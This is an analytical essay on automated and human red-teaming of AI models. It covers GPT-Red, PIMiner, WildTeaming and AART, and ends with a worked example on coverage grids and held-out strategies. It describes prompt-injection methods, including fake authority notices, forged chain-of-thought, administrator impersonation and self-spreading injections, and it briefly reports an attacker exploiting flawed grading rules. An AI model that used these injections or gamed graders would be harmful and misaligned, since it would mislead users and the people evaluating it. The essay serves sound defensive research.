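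Suppose a fake notice from head office works 60% of the time on bakery assistant A and 10% on assistant B, and a hard-luck story has the reverse success rates. An attacker trained only against A will learn to send only fake notices. If it faces both assistants equally often, fake notices alone succeed 35% of the time. Variety now increases its reward, because it can test which assistant it is facing, then use the notice on A and the story on B, and succeed 60% of the time.

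In general, if strategy k succeeds against defender j with probability qₖⱼ, and the attacker faces D defenders equally often, the best it can do is

(1/D) Σⱼ maxₖ qₖⱼ with a strategy chosen for each defender, and

maxₖ (1/D) Σⱼ qₖⱼ with one strategy for all of them.

The first value is higher only when no single strategy is best against every defender. If a third trick worked 70% of the time on both assistants, the attacker would do best to drop the notice and the story. Adding defenders therefore helps only if they have different weaknesses. Against nine fixed defenders, the attacker would also need at most nine strategies for any one task, although defenders that learn during training can force it to find more.

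To check whether GPT-Red adapted to its opponents, OpenAI trained an early version of it against nine fixed defenders. OpenAI then tested the attacks that succeeded against each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, and OpenAI concluded that the attacker had found diverse strategies specific to different models.

The result is good evidence that GPT-Red had not settled on one attack that worked everywhere, but weaker evidence that it used different strategies. An attacker that rewords the same kind of fake notice for each defender may produce versions that each work on only one. Attacks that succeed on a weak defender will also tend to fail on a strong one. Chance affects the result too, since successful attacks from the arena often failed when researchers reran them on the same model.

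Labelling the strategies in the nine sets of attacks would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI has published neither such labels nor a measurement of how much more varied the attacks became when it added defenders.

### What the 84% and 13% count

OpenAI's best-known comparison used an internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded "on 84% of scenarios compared to 13% for humans". But OpenAI's paper describes the same comparison as one of average attack success rate. The difference matters because one successful attempt is enough to break a scenario even if all the others fail, whereas those failures would lower an average.

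The 13% can't be the share of scenarios that the arena's participants collectively broke. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed include 109 that had succeeded against GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any scenario, so the participants broke at least 13 scenarios. GPT-5.1 faced at most 37 scenarios, which means they broke at least 35% of them.

The 13% also doesn't look like the success rate per attempt, which was no higher than 8.5% for any model in the arena. It is close to the success rate of the attacks that participants submitted for judging (12.8% across all 13 models), but this may be a coincidence. OpenAI may instead have replayed a collection of human attacks on GPT-5.1 and averaged the results. That would fit its paper, which describes removing the human attack from each environment and having the models write a new one. Most of the human attacks would then have been written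 for other models. In the arena's own collection, only 109 of 2,679 attacks came from successes against GPT-5.1.

The human attackers and GPT-Red also worked under different conditions. Participants in the arena didn't know which model they were attacking, and they chose their own scenarios, so some scenarios probably received little effort. GPT-Red could query the defender repeatedly and run code. The arena's organisers ran GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, and OpenAI doesn't state whether it did the same.

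When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without querying the defender, it did about as well as the human attackers. It did considerably better with access to the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. At least part of the gap between 13% and 84% therefore comes from testing and revising attacks.

But people in the arena could also test and revise their attacks, so it would be surprising if their final results were no better than a model's first guess. A likely explanation is that the human figure is an average over many separate attacks, while GPT-Red's is based on the attack it chose after a search. If someone tries 50 attacks and submits the only one that works, the success rate is 2% per attempt and 100% per submission.

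GPT-Red is still a very strong attacker. It beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of calls to the defender, so its training must have helped. But the published figures don't support the conclusion that it is six times as good as people, or that it broke many scenarios the whole crowd had failed to break.

The arena's human organisers had already chosen the user's task, where to place the attack and the harmful action, so GPT-Red only had to write the text. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers.

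### Another machine in the same arena

In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) at Pennsylvania State University tested PIMiner, the attacker that builds a library of strategies, in the same arena. They used 20 of the scenarios to build the library and the other 21 for testing. PIMiner stores what worked, selects up to three relevant strategies for each new scenario, and revises its attack after each failure, all without training the attacking model.

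PIMiner broke GPT-5.1 in 13 of the 21 test scenarios (61.9%) within ten tries each, although it had not practised on that model. This supports OpenAI's general finding that a machine can break many of the arena's scenarios quickly. Querying the target models while building the library cost only about $20, excluding the Claude subscription that ran the attacker.

PIMiner's first try succeeded in 28.6% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a human success rate of 1.0%. PIMiner probably does outperform humans, but by less than the difference between these rates, because it had built its library partly by attacking Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the human rate includes every early draft by every participant.

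By contrast, PIMiner broke Claude Opus 4.5, the arena's most robust model, in only one of 21 scenarios, whereas people had broken it in 13 of 37. But people had made about 12,000 attempts and PIMiner made only about 200, so both succeeded in about 0.5% of attempts. One success is too few to establish that PIMiner and people are equally good against this model, but it gives no sign that PIMiner was better.

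PIMiner's strategies were also fairly repetitive. Damianakis and Psounis report that two of the seven strategies in its library supplied about 80% of the examples it drew on.

### Attacks on live agents

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red outside the arena, on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system, a simulated copy to practise on, and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. After practising on the copy, it achieved all three on the real machine.

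In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten tasks. Both could carry lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. OpenAI ran each attacker three times, so the difference is unlikely to come from one lucky run.

These tests are more realistic than those in which the attacker writes text for a fixed slot, and they suggest that GPT-Red can adapt to systems it has not trained on. They reveal less about its originality. It fooled the vending machine by adding false details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator, and participants in the arena had often impersonated authority figures too.

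### Whether GPT-Red's attacks are new

An attack can be new to the defending model, to the company that trains it, or to everyone. For adversarial training, it only has to be new to the model, because the model can then learn from it. But OpenAI's argument that people can't supply the necessary diversity would gain more support if GPT-Red found attacks that people had missed.

OpenAI's main example is the "fake chain-of-thought" attack, in which fake reasoning can lead the model to treat the attacker's conclusion as one it has already reached. In its announcement, OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding this "novel class" of direct prompt injection.

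The arena's participants used the same strategy. Dziemian and colleagues found fake reasoning in 13,878 attempts, or about 5%. Some of their automatic labels may be wrong, and participants copied each other, so the count doesn't show that thousands of people thought of the strategy independently. But all 13,878 labels would have to be wrong for no participant to have used it.

The available dates don't show who used fake reasoning first. The arena took place in the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI's announcement traces GPT-Red's forerunners to the training of GPT-5.3, while its paper traces them to GPT-5.2, and neither gives the date when the attacker first produced fake reasoning. The paper claims only that the attack was "independently novel" at the time of discovery.

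It also cites a concurrent discovery by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They found that models identify the source of a text largely by how it sounds, even when a label states the source. When they added forged reasoning to requests that leading models had almost always resisted, the attacks succeeded about 60% of the time.

GPT-Red may have contributed by making the fake-reasoning attack much more effective. Arena participants succeeded in 4.3% of their attempts with it, and Dziemian and colleagues weren't sure that it would work on models that reason before answering. OpenAI later collected attacks from an automated attacker that specialised in the strategy, and these succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned on. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the models, tasks and selection of attacks differed. Still,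 a developer with only the human attempts could easily have underestimated how dangerous the strategy was.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found attacks that spread like a computer worm (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents copied the planted instructions into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. OpenAI plans to train future models to resist these attacks. GPT-Red evidently found a serious weakness, but some researchers already knew of the idea, since Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on worms that spread between AI agents.

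PIMiner's developers make the more modest claim that their system automates the discovery and organisation of strategies derived from methods already in the public literature. This automation can be very useful for training data, because a familiar strategy still has to be adapted to each new scenario and model. It is weaker evidence that machines can replace the people who come up with new strategies.

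### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI generated attacks with GPT-Red and included them in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. These are the main results from OpenAI's paper and its announcement:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Resisted more than 50% on every set, and up to 89% |
| GPT-Red attacking in a copy of the arena | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
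| Human attacks from the arena, replayed | Resisted all of them |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded |

For the first test, OpenAI ran each attack several times and ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This is harder than a random split because the model has to resist stronger attacks than any it has trained on. OpenAI also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding.

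The results suggest that the training carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks. They are less informative about unfamiliar attackers, since GPT-Red probably used many of the same strategies in both halves. A score just above 50% means almost half of the attacks in that set still worked, although OpenAI notes that grading errors prevent any model from scoring 100% on some tests.

The fall in GPT-Red's success in the arena is impressive, but the 84% and under 4% figures can't be compared directly, because the announcement's 84% is the share of scenarios it broke and the other figure is the share of attempts that succeeded. For example, if each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts would have an 87% chance of breaking a scenario. Real attempts aren't independent, and some scenarios are much harder than others, so GPT-Red probably broke fewer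 than 87% of scenarios.

GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the arena. One attack appeared to succeed, but OpenAI inspected it and found a grading error. These attacks are therefore no longer useful for finding failures in GPT-5.6. But people wrote them for models from 2025, and the Gemini tests by Shi and colleagues showed that a model that resists replayed attacks can still fail against adapted ones. OpenAI has not reported a test in which people adapted their attacks to GPT-5.6.

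Damianakis and Psounis give another reason for caution. SecAlign's developers trained this defence against prompt injection on two simple kinds of attack and reported that it resisted stronger, unfamiliar ones, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor. GPT-5.6 may well hold up better because it has had far more extensive training, but good results on held-out attacks don't guarantee that it will.

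OpenAI also didn't train a version of GPT-5.6 on human attacks alone. Its results are strong evidence that automated attacks can make a model more robust, but they don't show how much of the improvement an equally large set of human attacks would have produced. Many of the tests used attacks from GPT-Red or related attackers, which should favour a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks. However, GPT-5.6 also improved on TensorTrust, an outside benchmark based on attacks that people wrote in an online game.

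There is less evidence on over-refusal. OpenAI reports that it tested GPT-5.6 for unnecessary refusals and general ability, and that normal capabilities were unaffected. This is plausible because the training rewards defenders for completing the user's task. But OpenAI has published no refusal rates, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-5.6 became more cautious with harmless requests that look like attacks.

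### Multi-turn attacks, images and jailbreaks

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, attacks that use images, and jailbreaks, and plans to cover them better. So far, the comparison between GPT-Red and people uses the kind of attack GPT-Red has trained on most, a prompt injection written into a single place. Scale's red-teamers had their large lead in multi-turn jailbreaks. Today's automated attackers may have closed that gap, but a result from the arena can't establish that.

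Gaps in training can also create new weaknesses. Damianakis and Psounis report that at Anthropic, training a model to recognise injections in tool outputs made early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text a user had pasted. A model trained mostly on single-turn text attacks could similarly learn habits that fail in long conversations or on images. OpenAI has begun to cover images by giving GPT-Red an image generator, which it used in one example to produce a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address printed on it.

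The other gap is that OpenAI has published no coverage, entropy or Vendi score to measure the diversity of GPT-Red's attacks. It bases its claim that they are diverse mainly on "qualitative inspection", meaning that staff read the attacks and judged them varied. Damianakis and Psounis know of no public code that would let others calculate the scores.

The eight randomly chosen attacks in OpenAI's paper have different goals, including stealing passwords, redirecting payments and installing malicious software. Their strategies look less varied, since at least three of the eight contain fake reasoning. Eight attacks are too few to show that GPT-Red relies too heavily on one strategy. OpenAI could test this by taking equal numbers of successful attacks from GPT-Red and the arena's participants, then labelling them all with the same list of strategies.

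## Ways to combine human and automated red-teaming

Developers can use human and automated red-teaming together. In November 2024, OpenAI wrote that it used manual, automated and mixed methods. It noted that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* argues that better automation can free people to work on the most valuable areas and spare them some of the unpleasant content.

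Those areas depend on how the developer divides the work between people and machines. People can supply strategies for a machine to recombine, or plan a set of attacks for a machine to write. They can also set the goals and judges for an automated search, or test a model after it has trained on automated attacks. A developer can use several of these arrangements at once.

### Recombining strategies that people invented

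Chatbot users invent jailbreaks without anyone paying them. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, collected such jailbreaks from two public sets of conversations and had a language model combine their strategies into new attacks. The method has five steps:

1. Select single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flags, and keep the messages that draw a harmful response from a model with only light safety training. This left about 16,850 messages.
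2. Read about 200 of them and name the strategies by hand. The researchers found 35.
3. Have GPT-4 label the strategies in every message, including any that are missing from the list. It found 105,438 examples, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters.
4. Pick several strategies at random and have another model use them to disguise a new harmful request.
5. Discard any result that has drifted from the request or become harmless.

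One user of the bakery's assistant might have sent a fake notice from head office, and another might have dictated the first words of the assistant's reply. The automated system can combine both tricks in one message. The 5,688 clusters allow about 16 million pairs, although many will be near-duplicates or make no sense.

The users' messages contained about 6.3 strategies each, compared with 1.8 in a sample of 500 from Anthropic's early red-teaming data. The first step removed messages that had failed, which probably explains part of this difference.

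Against GPT-4, WildTeaming found a successful attack for 79.9% of harmful requests, about the same as PAIR's 78.6%. It had a clearer advantage in finding several different attacks for the same request. Jiang and colleagues measured how often each method found at least one, two, three, four or five different successful attacks in 30 tries. Averaged over these five thresholds, WildTeaming succeeded 60.1% of the time and PAIR 44.9%.

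The researchers then used WildTeaming to build WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 prompts with responses. It contains plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless prompts that resemble each kind. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples, with or without additional safety data. The first two results columns show the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last shows the share of harmless, jailbreak-like prompts that the model refused.

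| Added safety data | New WildTeaming attacks | DAN jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Earlier public datasets | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| WildJailbreak, all four kinds | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on the full set made the model much more robust with almost no increase in over-refusal. Surprisingly, it also made the model resist DAN jailbreaks better than training only on harmful prompts did. The model trained on the earlier public datasets failed against 27.3% of DAN jailbreaks, even though those datasets included DAN jailbreaks.

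The amount of data also mattered. Adding just 2,000 examples from WildJailbreak helped considerably, but the model needed up to 60,000 to score about 95% on a combined measure of resisting harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. This supports OpenAI's premise that training needs a lot of data, at least for this model and training method.

The last row of the table shows the typical failure of this arrangement. DAN jailbreaks succeeded about eight times as often as new WildTeaming attacks, which used the same pool of strategies as the training data. The researchers' collection method left gaps in that pool. They used only single-turn conversations, which excluded any strategy that takes ten messages. A trick for getting another customer's address from the bakery might also be missing, because a moderation tool that looks for hate and violence could easily overlook it.

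OpenAI used a simpler version of this arrangement to test its image generator, DALL-E 3. Human red-teamers found weaknesses involving misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. GPT-4 expanded their prompts into a larger set, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or sufficiently rewritten each one.

### Planning the attacks and letting a machine write them

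*AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model structured assignments similar to those STAR gave human red-teamers. Developers first choose the dimensions on which attacks should vary, such as the kind of harm, the format of the request and the region it concerns. A language model lists possible values for each dimension. People remove irrelevant values and decide how many attacks they want for each remaining value, and the model writes an attack for each selected combination. Because every attack is labeled, developers can see which combinations are missing.

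The researchers tried this on an imaginary writing application with users worldwide, and generated 3,269 prompts about dangerous or illegal activities. They searched the prompts for keywords from their three dimensions and found a region in 41.0%, a harm in 38.4% and a format in 14.8%. In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, the figures were 1.6%, 3.2% and 0.6%.

This comparison favors AART because Anthropic had not asked its workers to mention regions or formats. It still supports Radharapu and colleagues' narrower point that an old set of human attacks can be a poor test of a new application. They evaluated what the prompts contained but not how often the prompts made a model fail, so AART's prompts may be varied without being effective.

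The automated system also filled the dimensions unevenly. Five regions, including Micronesia, accounted for 53.4% of all regional keywords. Cockfighting was among the five most common harms, and thirteen formats appeared in only one prompt each. The researchers had deliberately skipped the step in which people edit the lists, so these results show what happens without human review. A developer could easily correct the numbers, for example by asking for fewer prompts about Micronesia.

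It is harder to tell whether a new value really makes an attack different. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, tested an earlier, automated version of PersonaTeaming that used invented people as a dimension. A language model rewrote each attack as a given person might have written it. The researchers wrote some of the personas themselves, and had a model generate others to suit each attack. They added these to RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming, with the following results:

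| Method | Share of attacks that succeeded | Diversity of wording |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 0.61 |
| With a political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| With a historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| With generated red-teaming experts | 23% | 0.62 |
| With generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 |

The historical revisionist persona was the most successful, but its attacks were less varied. They often set requests in the past, which was already one of RainbowPlus's strategies, so much of the gain may have come from using one strong strategy more often. Generated personas did not reduce variety, and the experts among them still doubled the success rate.

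Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas could be stereotyped. The distinctive words in successful attacks written for a stay-at-home mother persona included "homemade". A developer might believe it has covered parents when it has covered only a language model's idea of them. The researchers suggest that real people could supply examples of strategies from their own experience, which would give the model more detail than a job title and a list of traits.

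### Setting goals and judges for an automated search

People can also let a program choose the attack strategy. They decide what counts as a failure, write the grading rules, and limit what the program may do. The program then searches for attacks, while people read a sample of the results and correct the rules.

OpenAI's 2024 attacker worked roughly like this, except that a language model turned OpenAI's broad aims into specific goals. GPT-Red's training environments apply the same division of labour to agents on a much larger scale.

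This arrangement uses little human time per attack, but the search can only find failures that the rules cover. Human testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice in its replies. An automated search for hateful or violent speech would not have flagged those replies, even if it had produced many of them. Once testers had found the problem, OpenAI built safeguards and an automated test for unauthorised voices.

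Grading rules can also be wrong about kinds of failure that people already know. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker exploited such a mistake to earn rewards for harmless security scripts. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* warns that judging outputs will require more knowledge as models become more capable. A chemist may be more useful writing the rules for grading outputs about chemical weapons than writing another hundred jailbreaks on the subject.

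### Testing what the trained model still gets wrong

In the fourth arrangement, the developer trains a model on automated attacks, then asks people to attack the new version and adapt to its responses. If they find a strategy that works, the developer gives it to the automated attacker and repeats the cycle. One clear example of a new strategy may be enough for the automated attacker to generate variations.

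Several developers still pay for human red-teaming. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI had sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a new indirect prompt injection competition, 7.5 times the prize pool of the earlier arena. Participants attack models with safeguards in place, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week. It also runs private contests in which vetted people sometimes attack models without safeguards.

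Microsoft also announced its alliance of outside specialists less than two weeks after OpenAI introduced GPT-Red. Companies clearly still want human attackers even though strong automated ones exist. This is weaker evidence that developers need human attacks for training, since companies may instead want an independent test or early warning of a new strategy.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests new models with attacks from the company's public contests. In its November 2026 results, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Current models can therefore still be made to fail, but finding each failure takes many more attempts than it did in 2024.

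This arrangement fails most easily when people find nothing. The model may be robust, or the testers may have lacked time or skill. Participants in the original arena failed to break Claude Opus 4.5 in most scenarios, but that didn't prove those scenarios were safe.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack frontier models, because setting up attacks on agents takes more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot. The best performer in the original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. About 15,000 people have joined the community's online forum, and Fredrikson said that number would be falling if the company hadn't worked to keep them engaged. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates. Fredrikson has a commercial interest in the value of skilled red-teamers, but his account fits the arena's results,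 in which 50 people did most of the red-teaming.

### Evidence that human ideas may add little

All four arrangements depend on the assumption that human input improves the result, which a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme gives some reason to doubt. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including compliance with jailbreaks and prompt injections. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and used the score to choose its next idea.

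The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. They started 30 runs from these ideas, one per run, and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets of runs reached similar scores. Giving five cooperating agents five different human ideas didn't help either. On all seven problems with human proposals, the agents' best method beat the best one. However, the people couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents could try about 150 methods.

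If the same applied to attacks, developers could stop paying people for starting points. But Chen and colleagues caution that their comparison "does not test whether human ideas help", because the agents in both groups had read the same research, most of it presumably written by people. Without the literature review, agents in a run on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

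The goal was also different, because a search for a training method only has to find one that works well. A second method is useful only if it beats the first, whereas a training set of attacks benefits from different strategies even if they are weaker. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of the agents' proposals used the same basic method, which did no obvious harm, but a developer would have good reason to worry if the attacks in a training set were that similar.

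People had also chosen the fixed tests that the agents aimed at. For jailbreaks, these covered three forms of attack. When the agents worked towards only one test, their methods didn't generalise well. Chen and colleagues list unknown failures as a limitation, since an agent can't improve a score that nobody has defined. People who look for missing strategies help identify what to test for, which this experiment assumed had already been done.

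The study is more relevant to the gaps in an existing plan. Where goals are clear and a reliable judge exists, a good automated attacker may do as well without human examples. A developer could test this by copying the study's design, starting 30 searches from human-found strategies and 30 from the attacker's own ideas, then comparing how many strategies each group covered.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. A small, well-chosen set of examples can evidently achieve a lot. However, the early version had already had some safety training, and an audit is an easier test than an attacker who keeps adapting.

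Even if agents don't need human ideas, they may need people to steer them in different directions. In an earlier study, Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point so that they wouldn't all pursue similar ideas. For example, it suggested that one agent use interpretability tools and that another reweight the training data. A person can add this kind of variety by writing only a few sentences.

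### Errors that expansion multiplies

If a machine generates new attacks by expanding on human ones, the resulting dataset has the same gaps as the human attacks. The larger dataset can make these gaps harder to notice, because every category on the developer's list appears well covered.

Judge errors multiply too. Let s be the share of attempts that really succeed, c the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

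share of recorded successes that are real = sc / (sc + (1 − s)f).

Suppose a fairly good judge has a c of 90% and an f of 2% (invented figures). If 35% of attempts succeed, 96% of the recorded successes are real. If 0.5% succeed, as in the arena's attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 18% are real. A judge that worked well on last year's model can therefore fill a training set with false successes once the model becomes robust. If a machine then writes 100 variants of each recorded success without checking them again, it multiplies the false ones too.

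Using the same model in several roles could make this worse. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o wrote the attacks, responded to them and judged the responses. If it didn't recognise a kind of harm when responding, it might not recognise it when judging either. Having people check random samples of the successes and failures would catch many such errors.

Finally, a developer can't use the same human attacks both to generate variants for training and to test the model independently. Training on 100 variants of a fake notice from head office will probably help the model resist the original notice, even if the original was never in the training set. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data. A developer that runs its own tests should keep every attack that uses or resembles a tested strategy out of training.

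### A worked example: 10 strategies in 12 scenarios

The numbers in this example are invented. The bakery's developer has listed 10 strategies and 12 scenarios, which makes a grid of 120 cells. An automated attacker makes 300 attempts in each cell and succeeds at least once in 90 cells, so coverage is 75%. The developer can pay for 60 days of human red-teaming.

The red-teamers should begin with the 30 empty cells, because a human attack in a full cell adds little. They find that five cells make no sense, such as white text hidden in a telephone order. That leaves 25 to attack. The machine's 300 failures in each don't prove that the assistant is safe there. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

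p ≈ 3/n,

so the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. It could be higher for a person who tries something the machine didn't.

The red-teamers spend 20 days on these cells and fill 10 of them. Six of the 10 are in the same row, for a strategy that builds up slowly over several messages. The automated attacker is evidently bad at long conversations, and the developer should fix that instead of paying people to fill the rest of the row. Coverage is now 100 of the 115 sensible cells, or 87%.

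The red-teamers spend the other 40 days working without the grid. This work gets more of the budget because a new strategy can add 12 combinations, while filling an empty cell adds one. The developer recruits some people who haven't seen the list of strategies, including a former shop manager and two Polish speakers. It pays a bonus for the first example of any strategy that isn't on the list, and the red-teamers find three such strategies.

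The developer picks one of the three strategies at random, to avoid the temptation to choose the weakest, and sets it aside for testing. Neither the automated attacker nor anyone who prepares training data sees it. The developer also searches the existing training attacks for the same strategy and removes any matches, since the automated attacker may have found it independently.

The other two strategies become new rows, which adds 24 cells. The automated attacker, starting from the human examples, fills 19 of these cells. Coverage is now 119 out of 139 cells, or 86%. The developer has more kinds of attack than before, but coverage has fallen slightly because the list has grown. Coverage figures from before and after a change to the list therefore aren't comparable.

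The machine then writes more attacks until each of the 119 full cells has 50 that aren't near-copies, a total of 5,950. People check a random sample of 200 for judging errors, and the developer adds matched harmless prompts before training. Afterwards, people and the automated attacker both try to break the new model:

| Attacks used in the test | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
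|---|---|---|
| New attacks using trained strategies | 45% | 3% |
| New attacks using the held-out strategy | 40% | 25% |

Without the held-out strategy, the developer would have reported a fall from 45% to 3%. The second row suggests that the model has learned to resist the strategies it trained on, but that this resistance only partly carries over to others. A single held-out strategy is a small sample, and it might resemble one used in training. In the next round, the developer can add the held-out strategy to the training data and hold out a newly discovered one.

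### When to stop

The developer should decide when to stop before it sees the results. For a cell where no attack has succeeded, it can base that decision on the highest success rate it is willing to leave undetected. Lowering that limit from 1% to 0.1% in the example would take 3,000 failed attempts per cell. A machine can easily make that many, so human red-teamers should move on once they have tried their best ideas.

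It should stop adding variants to a full cell when they no longer improve the model's results on held-out attacks. Writing another 50 attacks for each cell in the example would double the dataset but probably do little about the 25%.

Deciding when to stop searching for new strategies is harder. Suppose each round consists of 40 days of open-ended red-teaming and costs $32,000, and the first three rounds find three new strategies, one and none. The cost per new strategy rises from about $11,000 in the first round to $32,000 in the second, and the third round finds nothing for the same money. The Good–Turing estimate would similarly suggest that another round would find little, but it only covers what the same people would find next. The developer should therefore try one more round with people of a different background, and stop if they also find nothing new.

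The developer should also check the held-out strategy before stopping. If the strategy still succeeds 25% of the time, the model isn't ready, even though the red-teamers have run out of ideas. The developer then needs a different source of attacks, a better training method, or a safeguard outside the model, such as staff approval of large discounts. If the developer later lets the assistant issue refunds, it should start the search again, because the grid has no column for refunds.
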